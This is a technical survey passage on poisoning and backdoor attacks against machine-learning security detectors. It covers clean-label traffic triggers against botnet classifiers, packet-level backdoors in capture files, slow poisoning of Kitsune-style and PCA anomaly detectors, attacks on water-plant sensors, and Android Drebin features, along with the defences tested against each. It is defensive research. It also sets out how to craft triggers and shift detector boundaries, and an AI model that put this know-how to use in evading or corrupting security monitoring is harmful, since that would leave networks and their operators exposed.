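Suppose an infected computer makes two connections to port 80 in one window. One is the 77-byte request from the Zeek manual, and the other sends 900 bytes in 10 packets over 2.0 seconds. The attacker then adds a third that sends 300 bytes in 4 packets over 3.0 seconds.

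| Feature | Two connections | With the third |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 2 | 3 |
| Packets sent, sum | 16 | 20 |
| Packets sent, minimum | 6 | 4 |
| Bytes sent, sum | 977 | 1,277 |
| Bytes sent, minimum | 77 | 77 |
| Bytes sent, maximum | 900 | 900 |
| Duration, maximum | 2.0 s | 3.0 s |

Packets, bytes and durations are never negative. If *C* is the set of existing values and *A* the set of added ones, then

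sum(*C* ∪ *A*) = sum(*C*) + sum(*A*) ≥ sum(*C*),

max(*C* ∪ *A*) ≥ max(*C*) and min(*C* ∪ *A*) ≤ min(*C*),

where the union keeps repeated values. Extra connections can therefore raise a count, a sum or a maximum but never lower one. A minimum can only fall. If a trigger called for a maximum of 500 bytes, nothing the attacker sent could produce it in this window, because the 900-byte connection is already there.

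Many different sets of connections produce the same vector. For example, four connections of 100, 200, 300 and 600 bytes have the same count, sum, minimum and maximum as four of 100, 250, 250 and 600. The vector also doesn't record the order of connections within the window. The attacker therefore has some freedom to choose an inconspicuous set, and an analyst who finds a suspicious vector has to go back to the log to learn which connections produced it.

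However, the statistics limit each other. For *n* connections (at least two), the sum must lie between (*n* − 1) × min + max and min + (*n* − 1) × max. Four connections with a minimum of 100 bytes and a maximum of 600 must add up to between 900 and 1,900 bytes. A sum of 2,500 would suggest an edited table or a faulty extractor. Such checks take little computation, but a trigger made of real connections will always pass them.

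Protocols restrict the attacker further. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of evasion attacks on flow-based detectors, lets the attacker change 42 features that depend on what the attacker's own machine sends and when. It treats the server's replies, the TCP flags and the protocol fields as fixed. That rule would exclude two of the features that Spelter and colleagues used as triggers, the backward packet rate and the total time between backward packets. The rule is a little strict, because a client can delay the server's replies by delaying its own requests. Phishers have more freedom because they write the whole page and so control most of its features directly, as *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out.

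For these reasons, *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) concludes that success rates measured in feature space systematically overestimate what an attacker could achieve with real traffic. It also describes an evasion method that can still succeed when the attacker can only alter outgoing packets as they are sent. The method predicts how the flow's features will develop and chooses each change accordingly, and it got past most of the tested classifiers at least 64.2% of the time.

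### Finding connections that produce the trigger

Severi and colleagues worked backwards from the features in their 2023 attack, first looking for those that most influence the model, as the lead author's earlier attack on malware classifiers had done. If the attacker can query the detector, SHAP can rank the features. Otherwise, the attacker can train a simple decision tree on similar data and see which features it relies on. The researchers then chose target values near the high end of the normal range, which makes sense when added connections can only raise most features.

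Real traffic may be unable to produce a combination of targets chosen this way. The researchers therefore searched for an existing window whose features were close to the targets, and used the connections behind those features as the trigger. Some machine had already produced this traffic, so they did not have to prove separately that the trigger was possible. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, distinguishes two attacks on network data in the same way. One selects unmodified real flows as examples for the model, and the other edits feature values without checking whether traffic could produce them. Nassiri treats only the second as a weakness of the model that may not carry over to a real network.

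During data collection, an ordinary machine under the attacker's control makes the trigger connections. They do no damage, so they are correctly labeled "benign", which makes this clean-label poisoning. After training, malware on an infected machine makes the same connections alongside its own, and the model should then classify the whole window as benign.

### Success against botnet detectors

The main tests used CTU-13, a dataset of real botnet traffic that the Czech Technical University recorded together with ordinary traffic. The detector had to recognise a botnet called Neris. Severi and colleagues also tested another botnet, Ares, in the CIC-IDS 2018 data, and two tasks unrelated to malware in ISCX 2016, distinguishing file transfers from video, and chat from video. They attacked two types of model, a feed-forward neural network and gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many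 small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.

For its 2024 paper, the group reran the attack against gradient boosting on CTU-13. Averaged over two ways of choosing features, the backdoor worked 51% of the time with 0.1% of the training set poisoned, 86% with 0.5% and 88% with 1%. Poisoning more than 1% did not help, and at 5% the average fell to 80%.

These poisoning rates are percentages of windows, so they are not comparable with Spelter and colleagues' 0.001% of flows. In a network of 1,000 equally active machines, each machine supplies 0.1% of the windows, however long the recording lasts. An attacker with one machine could reach a poisoning rate of 0.1% only by making the trigger connections in every one of that machine's windows, and would need ten machines to reach 1%. The lowest rate in the experiments is therefore plausible for an attacker with a foothold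 in a medium-sized company, but much less plausible in a network of 100,000 machines.

The attack seems to have worked less well on the neural network, with a success rate of about 65% in one of the 2024 tests, although Severi and colleagues report notable success against both models with 0.1% to 0.5% of the data poisoned. The difference may come from how the models draw boundaries. A decision tree can use a few thresholds to isolate a small region of unusual values and classify it separately, while a neural network's output tends to vary more smoothly between neighbouring points. The researchers could choose good features without access to the victim's model, because the ranking from a substitute decision tree also worked.

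The experiments also included detectors that use features learned by an autoencoder instead of hand-designed statistics. These features make the attack harder to plan, because each one can combine many statistics, and an added connection may change many features at once. The attack is still possible in principle, because the encoder computes the features from the same traffic, so a repeated pattern of connections can still produce a consistent pattern in the features that the classifier can learn.

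### Hiding the trigger and filtering it out

A full set of trigger connections can look odd, so Severi and colleagues tested two ways to make the trigger less conspicuous. A reduced trigger drops the connections that do not affect the chosen features, such as those on other ports. It needs less traffic, and its results followed the same trend as the full trigger's, with a lower average success rate. The resulting windows may still look abnormal, however. A generated trigger keeps the chosen features and fills in the rest of the log with plausible values from a Bayesian network, a model of which log fields depend on which others, trained on ordinary traffic.

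The researchers then tried to find the poisoned windows with an isolation forest, an anomaly detector that splits the data at random and flags points that it can separate quickly, but it was ineffective. They also compared the logs directly using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, and found that the generated triggers were close to the original traffic. However, the generated triggers are invented log entries, so an attacker would still have to send traffic that Zeek recorded in exactly that way.

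The group's 2024 defence relies on the attack's need for influential features. It keeps only the four most informative features, groups similar benign-labelled windows into clusters (about 700 in one experiment), and assumes that the largest cluster is clean. A model trained on that cluster and the malicious examples should do badly on poisoned clusters, because they pair values typical of malware with a benign label. The defence adds the clusters on which the model does best to the training set, retrains the model, and repeats until it has accepted 80% of the clusters. It then discards the rest.

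The table shows averages for gradient boosting on CTU-13. The last column gives the share of poisoned windows with a generated trigger that the filter failed to remove.

| Poisoning rate | Full trigger, no defence | Full trigger, filtered | F1 after filtering | Generated trigger, no defence | Generated poison left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51% | 0% | 0.86 | 30% | 31% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 6% | 0.95 | 42% | 50% |
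| 1% | 88% | 0.2% | 0.95 | 52% | 49% |
| 2% | 86% | 0% | 0.87 | 51% | 38% |
| 5% | 80% | 0% | 0.97 | 62% | 65% |

The filter almost eliminated the full trigger but sometimes lowered F1 considerably. F1 fell much more for the neural network, to between 0.46 and 0.65. The network's false-positive rate was between 0.8% and 1.6%, which would produce many false alarms where traffic is heavy. Severi and colleagues also tried replacing the suspicious values with ones drawn from accepted clusters instead of discarding the windows. For gradient boosting, this usually preserved more accuracy, but the full trigger then worked about 10% of the time for most of the poisoning rates.

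Generated triggers are less effective without a defence, but a third to two thirds of their poisoned samples get past the filter. A milder version of the filter, which looks for clusters with an unusual effect on the model, kept F1 near 0.97, but the generated trigger still succeeded 36% to 46% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the trigger succeeded more often than with no defence.

Against the neural network, the generated trigger often worked without any poisoning. The extra connections alone made a clean model classify malicious windows as benign, which is evasion rather than a backdoor attack. Severi and colleagues measured success on malicious windows that a clean model classifies correctly. This excludes malware the detector would have missed anyway, but it excludes the evasion effect only if the clean model is also tested on the windows with the trigger added. They left this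 evasion case out of their tests of the defence because cleaning the training data would not fix it.

They also tested a defence that trains a neural network on random labels to make it forget, then restores its accuracy with clean data. When the clean data amounted to 5% of the training set, the defence reduced the attack's success against the neural network from about 65% to 30%. It did not stop the attack with 1%, and even 10% did not stop it entirely. Network operators may find that much verified traffic hard to obtain, because experts have to check it.

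### Extra packets in a capture file

In *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), Chathoth and Lee built triggers one level lower, out of packets. PCAP is the usual file format for recorded traffic. The attacker supplies recordings from devices they control, containing only benign, correctly labelled traffic. The victim gets its examples of malicious traffic from trusted sources. The attacker knows which features the feature extractor computes but cannot tamper with it, and does not know the model's design.

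The trigger is a short burst of extra packets that shifts the statistics of the traffic around it. Packets copied from elsewhere in the recording would be easy to notice. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges them by number, so a packet from another conversation usually won't fit. Wireshark, a common program for inspecting traffic, would then warn of reused ports, acknowledgements of data missing from the recording, or packets out of order. Lost packets cause some of these warnings on healthy networks too, but an unusual number of them would look suspicious. Chathoth and Lee constructed packets that fit the protocol, and Wireshark gave no warning in the example they show.

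Traffic that raises no warnings can still look unnatural. In that example, the added packets all have the same length and are evenly spaced in time, which a person reading the recording might well find strange. The researchers also wrote both sides of some exchanges into the file. To do the same on a live network, the attacker would have to control the machine that replies or know how it would respond.

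Chathoth and Lee used two datasets. One comes from a small industrial control system in which an electric motor simulates a liquid pump. The other contains more than 7 million packets from nine internet-connected devices under various attacks. The features were the 115 traffic statistics used by Kitsune, an anomaly detector. Many of these are means and standard deviations, which an attacker can raise or lower by adding packets. For example, adding five 100-byte packets to five 900-byte packets lowers the mean size from 900 bytes to 500. The attacker is therefore less constrained than one who can change only counts, sums and maxima.

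The next table gives the success rates with 2% of the training data poisoned, mostly through a single device. For comparison, it also shows how many training labels the researchers had to change from malicious to benign to make the model miss every attack without a trigger.

| Attack in the test traffic | Success rate at 2% | Labels changed for 100% success |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial: Modbus flooding | 98% | 60% |
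| Industrial: ICMP flooding | 97% | 35% |
| Industrial: TCP SYN flooding | 82% | 45% |
| Industrial: man in the middle | 78% | 40% |
| Devices: ARP | 98% | 40% |
| Devices: wiretapping | 95% | 35% |
| Devices: fuzzing | 92% | 15% |
| Devices: Mirai botnet | 39% | 80% |

The comparison favours the backdoor, because the label-changing attack had to reach 100% success and the backdoor did not. The two also have different effects, since changing labels makes the detector miss attacks with or without a trigger. Still, the backdoor clearly needs less poisoned data. Chathoth and Lee summarise their result as a successful backdoor with 1% or less of the training data poisoned. They tested poisoning rates from 0.5% to 10%, and the breakdown by attack above is for 2%.

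They attribute the poor result on Mirai to the small number of packets that each device contributed. Sending the trigger's packets closer together improved the result. Longer bursts also generally worked better, as expected if the trigger works by shifting averages. Convolutional networks and deeper or shallower networks were all vulnerable to the fuzzing backdoor at a poisoning rate of 10%, and still classified normal data with at least 99% accuracy.

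It is less certain what these success rates measure. Chathoth and Lee compare how the backdoored model classifies attack traffic with and without the trigger. That comparison does not show how a clean model would classify attack traffic with the trigger. A burst of harmless packets that changes the averages could make an attack look more benign to any model, just as the generated trigger did with Severi and colleagues' neural network. Kitsune's extractor produces a feature vector for every packet, and the researchers define success as the share of samples with triggers that the model misclassifies, so it is unclear whether the harmless trigger packets count along with the attack packets.

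### Why activation clustering missed the backdoor

Chathoth and Lee then tried to detect their backdoor with activation clustering, which groups examples by the responses in the network's last hidden layer. They divided everything the backdoored model had classified as benign into two groups. If the model recognised attacks by their trigger, those attacks should have been grouped separately from the truly benign traffic, but they were spread over both groups.

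The silhouette score gave a similar result. It compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, and approaches 1 when the groups are well separated. It was 0.62 for two groups, 0.73 for three and 0.72 for four, so the data did not split naturally into two groups, benign and triggered.

The method did fail here, but the failure is fairly narrow. Benign traffic from several kinds of devices could easily form three or four groups with no attacker involved, and a method that always produces two clusters will then divide it incorrectly. The 2024 defence avoided this by allowing hundreds of clusters. Chathoth and Lee also clustered attacks that already carried the trigger, whereas a defender cleaning a training set would look for poisoned benign traffic among other benign traffic.

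Clustering has worked on an easier backdoor. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) considered it unrealistic for an attacker to edit flow records directly, so they changed time to live, which a sender can easily set and which Bachl and colleagues also used. They gave 1% of the flows a maximum time to live of 66, a value that did not occur in the original data, and relabelled the malicious ones as benign. They then clustered the flows that the model called benign by how much each feature contributed to the verdict. Of 3,236 flows with the trigger value, 3,233 were in the same cluster.

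Removing the neural-network connections that this cluster relied on raised the model's detection rate for triggered attacks from 5% to 91%, with almost no loss on clean traffic. But listing the values in the time-to-live column would also have exposed this trigger. Høyheim and colleagues also changed labels, which was not possible in the two traffic-only attacks. Their result does not show that the method would find a trigger made of ordinary values under correct labels.

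### What the attacker has to know and supply

Both traffic-only attacks assume that the attacker knows the features. This is realistic for the basic measurements, since Zeek and Kitsune are public, but each organisation decides how to use those measurements. A sender does not know when the windows begin, so a burst meant to raise a count to 40 in one 30-second window might cross a boundary and add 25 to one window and 15 to the next. Exact knowledge may matter less if the trigger disturbs many statistics together. Chathoth and Lee's attack on the fuzzing data worked with jitter, packet-size or socket features alone and with all 115 features together, and it worked best with packet sizes.

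Severi and colleagues also assume the attacker has a small sample of data with the same distribution as the victim's training set. Someone who controls one office computer can record that computer's traffic but may see little of anyone else's. A public dataset could serve as a substitute, but detectors often rely on peculiarities of the network that supplied their training data, so the most influential features in one network may matter little in another. An attacker who had to rank features on CTU-13 and then poison a detector trained on a company's own traffic would have a harder task than the one tested in the paper.

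The poisoned traffic then has to enter a training set with a benign label, which could happen if a detector learns from the network it protects. *WAPP* (2026), a study of web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, treats everyone whose requests enter the learning phase as a possible attacker, and filters out untrusted requests before deriving any rules. A network detector could likewise learn only from machines with a known history, although this would not stop an attacker who had taken over one of them. That attacker would have to avoid visible malicious activity on the machine while the defender collected data, because an investigation could lead the defender to remove or relabel all of the machine's traffic.

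Høyheim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also publish a poisoned dataset on a popular hosting site or imitate the page of a well-known dataset. This attacker would choose the labels and could edit the feature table directly, so they would not be restricted to real traffic. That restriction matters most for an attacker inside the monitored network. Neither group tested that case from start to finish, with live packets, labels assigned by the operator and a detector trained on the resulting data.

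## Anomaly detectors that learn normal traffic while running

The network backdoors described so far teach a classifier to link a trigger with the label "benign". Many autoencoder detectors instead learn without labels, from traffic that the operator assumes to be normal, so an attacker tries to change what they learn as normal. One such detector is Kitsune (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018), whose 115 features Chathoth and Lee borrowed for their packet-level backdoor. Kitsune was designed for cheap routers, which have little memory and nobody to label their traffic. It learns from each packet as it arrives and then discards the packet.

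### Statistics that fade

For every packet, Kitsune computes statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and between the same two machines. Storing the recent packets of every conversation would take too much memory. For each stream of values, such as the packet sizes in one conversation, Kitsune therefore keeps running totals: a weight *w* (a fading count of packets), the sum *S* of the values and the sum *Q* of their squares. Before it adds a new value, it multiplies the totals by a decay factor

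*d*(*t*) = 2^(−λ*t*),

where *t* is the time since the previous value and λ sets the speed of forgetting. With *t* in seconds, old values lose half their weight every 1/λ seconds. A new value *x* then changes the totals to

*w* ← *d*·*w* + 1, *S* ← *d*·*S* + *x*, *Q* ← *d*·*Q* + *x*².

The mean is *S*/*w*, and the standard deviation is √|*Q*/*w* − (*S*/*w*)²|.

Suppose λ is 1 and a 100-byte packet follows a 900-byte packet after one second. The first packet counts half as much as the second, so the mean is (450 + 100) / 1.5, or about 367 bytes, compared with 500 for an ordinary average. If the gap is ten seconds, the first packet hardly counts and the mean is about 101 bytes.

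Kitsune computes 23 such statistics for each of five values of λ, from 5 down to 0.01, which gives the 115 features. They describe packet sizes, packet counts and the delays between packets. Timing can expose attacks that don't change the packets' content. For example, if someone intercepts a camera's video stream, the packets may be unchanged but arrive less regularly.

### Small autoencoders and one threshold

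Kitsune first observes which features rise and fall together, and sorts them into groups of limited size (at most ten in the main tests). Each group gets its own small autoencoder, with a middle layer about three quarters as wide as the input. The narrow layer stops the network from simply copying its input, so it has to learn how the features in the group usually relate to each other. For an input *x* of *n* features and its reproduction *y*, the error is

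RMSE(*x*, *y*) = √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² / *n*).

A final autoencoder takes the errors of all the small ones as input, and its own error is the packet's anomaly score. It can detect a change in how the groups behave together, such as when two errors that usually rise at the same time stop doing so. Splitting the work is also faster, with 35 small autoencoders processing about 5,400 packets a second on a Raspberry Pi, compared with about 1,000 for a single large one.

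In the simplest version, the alarm threshold φ is the highest score of any packet during training. Kitsune then raises an alarm for a packet with score *s* if

*s* ≥ βφ,

where the operator chooses β, which is at least 1. A larger β means fewer false alarms and more missed attacks.

Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on nine attacks, most of them on a network of eight surveillance cameras. For the ninth, they infected a security camera on a home-style Wi-Fi network with the Mirai botnet. Kitsune trained on the first million packets of each recording, which took between 8 and 52 minutes. It did better overall than two other detectors that learn from a stream, and on several attacks it beat detectors that could store the data and go through it repeatedly. The researchers set the thresholds afterwards so that the false positive rate was either zero or 0.1%, which an operator without labels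 cannot do. The results therefore show that attacks tend to score higher than normal traffic, but not how well a threshold chosen during training would separate them. Training for less than an hour also misses differences between day and night or between weekdays and weekends.

### When the training traffic is not clean

The design treats all traffic in the training phase as benign, and Mirsky and colleagues warn that an intruder who is already on the network may escape detection. The autoencoders may learn to reproduce the intruder's traffic and so give it low scores. A single strange packet can also raise the threshold permanently, because φ is the highest score seen in training. If ordinary packets score up to 0.2 and one attack packet scores 1.0 during training, a later attack that scores 0.8 raises no alarm. Mirsky and colleagues also suggest fitting a probability distribution to the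 training scores and raising an alarm for very unlikely scores, which should depend less on any one packet.

After training, Kitsune's weights and threshold stay fixed, and only its traffic statistics continue to update. Later traffic therefore cannot poison the model, but the model also cannot adapt to changes in the network. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that Kitsune could keep training indefinitely if it scored each packet first and learned only from those with low scores.

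That rule would keep obvious attacks out of the training data. It would still admit traffic just inside the boundary, and each such packet could move the boundary slightly outwards. In slow poisoning, an attacker keeps sending such packets until the detector accepts traffic that it would originally have flagged.

### Why forgetting makes slow poisoning cheaper

It is hard to calculate how much a given packet changes an autoencoder, but the calculation is simple for a detector that accepts any point within a distance *r* of the mean of its training points and then adds that point to the training data. If an attacker wants this detector to accept a malicious point at a distance of 4*r* from the mean, the mean has to move *R* = 3*r* towards that point to put it on the boundary.

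Assume first that the attacker supplies every new point. The detector rejects anything farther away than *r*, so the most effective point lies on the boundary in the direction of the target. If the detector began with *n* points and never forgets any, the *k*th new point has a weight of 1/(*n* + *k*) and moves the mean by *r*/(*n* + *k*). After *M* points, the mean has moved by

*R* = *r*[1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *M*)] ≈ *r* ln(1 + *M*/*n*),

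so the attacker needs *M* ≈ *n*(exp(*R*/*r*) − 1) points. Each step is smaller than the last because the accumulated data weighs more and more.

A detector with a fixed memory gives every new point the weight 1/*n* and lets older data fade or drop out. Every step then has the same length, *r*/*n*, and the attacker needs only *M* = *nR*/*r* points. For *n* = 1,000, the two rules give these approximate numbers:

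| Distance the mean must move | Points needed, unlimited memory | Points needed, fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18*r* | 197 | 180 |
| *r* | 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2*r* | 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3*r* | 19,100 | 3,000 |

Nelson and Joseph proved the exponential result in 2006. The result is less reassuring than it looked because a detector of this kind adapts less and less to legitimate changes as its data accumulates, as Nelson (2010) points out in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. Forgetting old data helps a detector keep up with those changes but also makes the attack easier. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, derived the result for fixed memory and concluded that a detector of that kind is not secure unless something limits the attacker's access to the data.

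Kloft and Laskov tried a more careful way of discarding stored points, in which each new point replaces the one closest to it so that the memory stays varied. The attack still advanced at a steady rate. That rate was much lower with two features than with 100, where it was close to the rate for the ordinary fixed memory.

The frequency of retraining matters too. Nelson shows that if a detector with unlimited memory retrains only *T* times during the attack, the attacker needs at least

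*M* = *n*[(1 − *R*/(*rT*))^(−*T*) − 1]

points. To move the mean by 3*r* with *n* = 1,000, that is about 34,400 points over ten retrainings and 255,000 over four. Three retrainings are never enough, because the mean moves by less than *r* each time. Infrequent retraining thus protects this detector.

### When the attacker supplies only part of the traffic

On most networks, ordinary traffic continues during an attack and pulls the mean back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points to a detector with fixed memory, and the mean has already moved a distance *D*. An attack point moves it forward by *r*/*n*. An ordinary point moves it back by *D*/*n* on average, because ordinary traffic is still centred on the original mean. The two effects balance when ν*r* = (1 − ν)*D*, so the expected shift can never exceed

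*D*_max = *r*ν/(1 − ν).

Continuing the attack for longer does not move the mean past this limit. An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the mean by at most about 0.05*r*, and one who controls 20% can move it by at most 0.25*r*. A shift of 3*r* requires 75%. The actual shift can differ from the expected one by chance, but Kloft and Laskov show that the difference disappears as the memory and the number of points grow.

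The limit depends on the detector always accepting all ordinary traffic. If the mean moves so far that the detector rejects ordinary points, those points no longer pull the mean back. These rejections are also false alarms, so a defender can notice them and stop the updates. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), a longer version of Kloft and Laskov's work, adds a limit for attacks when the defender keeps the false-positive rate bounded.

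Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 normal requests to a real web server and 20 types of attack on web software. The attacks lay only 0.06*r* to 0.18*r* outside the boundary. An attacker who supplied all new traffic had to overwrite at most 35% of the stored requests. One who supplied only part of the new traffic had to supply 5% to 15% of it, depending on the attack. For one attack, the formula gave a minimum of 15.2%, and in a simulation the poisoning failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

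Long memory adds little protection at these short distances. An attacker needs 197 points to move the mean by 0.18*r* with unlimited memory and 180 without it (first row of the table). Features that put more distance between attacks and normal traffic would have helped this defender more than unlimited memory.

The attacker's share of the training data also depends on how much traffic one model covers. An attacker who controls one of 1,000 equally active machines could barely shift a mean computed across all of them. If the operator trains a separate model for each machine, the same attacker may supply most of the training data for one model.

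### Slow poisoning on a backbone network

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied poisoning against a detector that uses principal component analysis (PCA) in *Antidote*. PCA finds the few directions in which a set of measurements varies most. Traffic on many network links, for example, rises and falls together over the day, so a few directions describe most of the normal variation. The detector measures the variation those directions don't explain and raises an alarm if it is large, much as an autoencoder does with its reproduction error.

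An attacker can add irregular traffic along one route while the detector is learning. PCA then takes variation on that route to be normal, and a later denial-of-service attack along it leaves a smaller unexplained remainder. Nelson reports tests with traffic from Abilene, a backbone network in the United States, recorded every five minutes. The clean detector missed 3.67% of simulated attacks. Extra traffic that raised the average volume on the affected links by 10% raised that figure to 28% if the attacker could observe only one link, and to 38% if the attacker knew the traffic on all of them. (In an earlier summary, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), the group had reported 24% for the less informed attacker.)

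Spreading the poisoning over several weeks let the attacker add less extra traffic at once. The detector retrained every week, after discarding any period it had flagged. When the extra traffic grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half the attacks after three weeks. Reaching the same miss rate in a single week required an increase of about 18%.

The group's defence, Antidote, replaces the variance that PCA normally maximises with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. A few extreme values can greatly inflate a variance but hardly affect a median. Antidote's alarm threshold also depends less on outliers. In the one-week tests, Antidote missed about half as many attacks as the original detector. When the extra traffic grew by 2% a week, Antidote missed fewer than 20% of attacks after ten weeks, while the original detector missed more than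 50%. When the extra traffic grew faster, Antidote began to reject most of it, so its miss rate fell again.

The tests over several weeks used simulated traffic without drift. In the real Abilene recording of about six months, traffic changed so much that the PCA detector often performed poorly from one week to the next, even without an attacker. Nelson could not tell whether other networks change as much. The slow attack therefore remains untested on drifting traffic, which is what makes weekly retraining necessary. Drift could hide the attacker's added traffic, but it could also undo that traffic's effect on the detector.

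### False sensor readings in a water plant

The same problem arises in industrial plants when the detector is an autoencoder. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik (2020) used data from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant in Singapore built for research, and found that the autoencoder withstood poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the dataset. Later that year, in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) got a very different result with data from the same plant.

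In the later tests, the attacker controls one water-level sensor and knows everything about the detector. The attacker wants to report a false level later, so that a tank overflows or runs dry without an alarm. The detector retrains only on readings that did not raise an alarm, so the attacker has to shift the reported values gradually.

Kravchik and colleagues tried poisoning an autoencoder for seven attacks. When the autoencoder examined sequences of two readings, the simpler of two poisoning methods succeeded for all seven, with at most 11 poisoned samples. With sequences of 30 readings, it succeeded for six and needed between 5 and 39 samples. A longer sequence contains more evidence of how the signal normally develops, and a false value has to fit all of it.

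A stricter alarm threshold also made poisoning harder. The researchers scaled the signals to between −0.5 and 0.5 and normally allowed an error of 0.2. When they halved this to 0.1, poisoning took more samples and often failed. On this dataset the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms, so the original setting helped the attacker without preventing any false alarms. Raising β in Kitsune would make poisoning easier if Kitsune continued to learn from packets below its threshold.

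Such settings may explain why the two studies disagree, though Kravchik and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Their tests also covered only the three or four sensors and devices most relevant to each attack, out of 51 recorded signals. A detector that modelled more of the plant might detect that a falsified water level did not match the flow through the pipes. The researchers simulated the attacks by altering normal data because the true water levels during the recorded attacks were unknown.

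### Adapting to drift

Operators cannot avoid these attacks just by switching off retraining, because a detector that is not retrained can become useless as the data drifts. Kravchik and colleagues cite an experiment with two recordings made at different times in the same water plant, where drift made a detector trained on the older recording useless on the newer one.

*Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists the usual ways to adapt. A defender can retrain from scratch on a window of recent data, update an existing network in small steps, maintain a changing set of models, or let the model assign pseudo-labels to new traffic, as the 2021 intrusion detector INSOMNIA does for some of its labels. Retraining on a recent window is closest to the fixed memory in the derivation above. Small updates can cause catastrophic forgetting,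 in which a network loses earlier knowledge as it learns from new data.

*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) compares its own remedy with two earlier ones, OWAD and SSF. OWAD estimates which weights mattered most for the old data and penalises changes to them. SSF stores selected old samples and trains on them again. Both need people to label new traffic, which Mousavipour and colleagues wanted to avoid.

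The system starts from labelled examples of normal and malicious traffic. An autoencoder turns each input into a vector, and the system measures how similar that vector is to the average vector for normal traffic. It fits one bell curve to the similarity scores of the normal examples and another to those of the malicious ones, then labels each new input according to which curve makes its score more likely. A statistical test compares the old and new scores. If they differ, the system retrains on a small selection of old and new samples, training the new network to preserve the similarities computed by the previous one.

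On three datasets, this improved F1 by up to 11.72% over OWAD and up to 7.42% over SSF. One of them, CIC-IDS-2017, covers only five days of staged traffic and contains the errors that Engelen and colleagues found, so results on it are weak evidence about drift over months.

The comparison measures how well the systems follow drift, but not how well they resist an attacker who steers it. The average normal vector works much like the mean in the simple detector. The system labels traffic just on the normal side of the boundary "normal" and can train on it in the next round, which may pull the average towards the attacker's target. The old samples and the teacher network help the system retain what it learned earlier, which should slow such an attack. The attack would also be harder to aim, because the network computes the vectors from real traffic and changes with every update.

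*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes a system that detects drift without labels and adapts without retraining on old traffic. It keeps earlier knowledge only in its weights, by combining old and new weights and freezing part of the network. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) adds a check that compares each proposed update with the model already in service before the update is deployed.

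Such a check could stop an update that makes the detector worse in general. Slow poisoning may pass it, because the updated detector can still perform well on everything except the one kind of attack the attacker is preparing. Recent traffic is risky for testing as well as training, since the attacker may have supplied some of it. A defender could add a fixed collection of known attacks, stored where live traffic cannot alter it, and check whether their anomaly scores fall from one update to the next. A steady fall would reveal a shifting boundary before any of these attacks got past the detector, provided the collection included something close to the attacker's target.

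## How an Android app becomes a feature vector, and early backdoors in it

A network detector works from the traffic that passes its sensor, whereas an Android detector usually gets the complete app before anyone runs it. Designers of Android detectors therefore have much more data to choose from, and most feature extractors use only a small part of the file. The features they choose determine which changes to an app can affect the model's input, and so where an attacker can place a trigger.

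### What an APK contains

An APK is a ZIP archive. Google's Android Developers page *Reduce your app size* lists its main parts, of which only the manifest is mandatory.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| AndroidManifest.xml | The app's name and version, the access rights it requests and the libraries it refers to |
| classes.dex | The app's compiled code |
| lib/ | Native libraries, which hold code compiled for a particular type of processor |
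| assets/ | Other files that the app can open while it runs |
| res/ and resources.arsc | Images, screen layouts and text in each language |
| META-INF/ | Signature files |

The code in classes.dex is bytecode, a compact set of instructions for Android's runtime. *BinCtx* (2025), which introduces a detector for unwanted app behaviour, describes three sections in such a file: a header, an index of names (strings, types, methods) and a data area that holds the code. An extractor can therefore identify which functions an app calls without its source code.

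According to *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset* (2026), static features come mainly from the manifest and the bytecode. Native libraries, assets and resources often go unread. (The unread resource files matter again when antivirus scanners assign the labels.)

### Drebin's ones and zeros

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, introduced the detector whose features the app-store experiment in the first section used. Drebin collects eight sets of strings from an app. Four come from the manifest:

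- the hardware the app asks for, such as the camera;
- the permissions it requests;
- the names of its components, such as screens and background services;
- the intents it listens for, which are system messages such as the notice that the phone has restarted.

The other four come from the bytecode:

- calls to restricted parts of Android's API, the built-in functions that apps use to reach the phone's data and hardware;
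- the permissions those calls actually use;
- suspicious calls, such as those that read the device's identity number;
- network addresses.

The feature vector has about 545,000 positions, one for each distinct string in the dataset. A position is 1 if the app contains that string and 0 otherwise. Nearly all positions are 0 for any one app. *AndroTruth* (2025), a malware dataset that still uses Drebin-style features, reports an average of 99.1 positions set to 1 per app.

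Drebin's model is a linear support vector machine, which is much simpler than a neural network. It gives each string a weight *w*ₛ and adds up the weights of the strings in the app *x*:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₛ, summed over every *s* in *x*.

Drebin classifies the app as malicious if *f*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *t*. The next table applies this rule to an invented app that secretly sends expensive text messages. The weights are averages that Arp and colleagues published for three real malware families.

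| Feature | Weight | Value in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Telephony hardware | 0.57 | 1 |
| Permission to send text messages | 0.84 | 1 |
| Permission to read the phone's state | 0.50 | 1 |
| Call that sends a text message | 0.52 | 1 |
| Path to a program that gives full control of the phone | 1.30 | 0 |
| Permission to delete apps | 0.58 | 0 |

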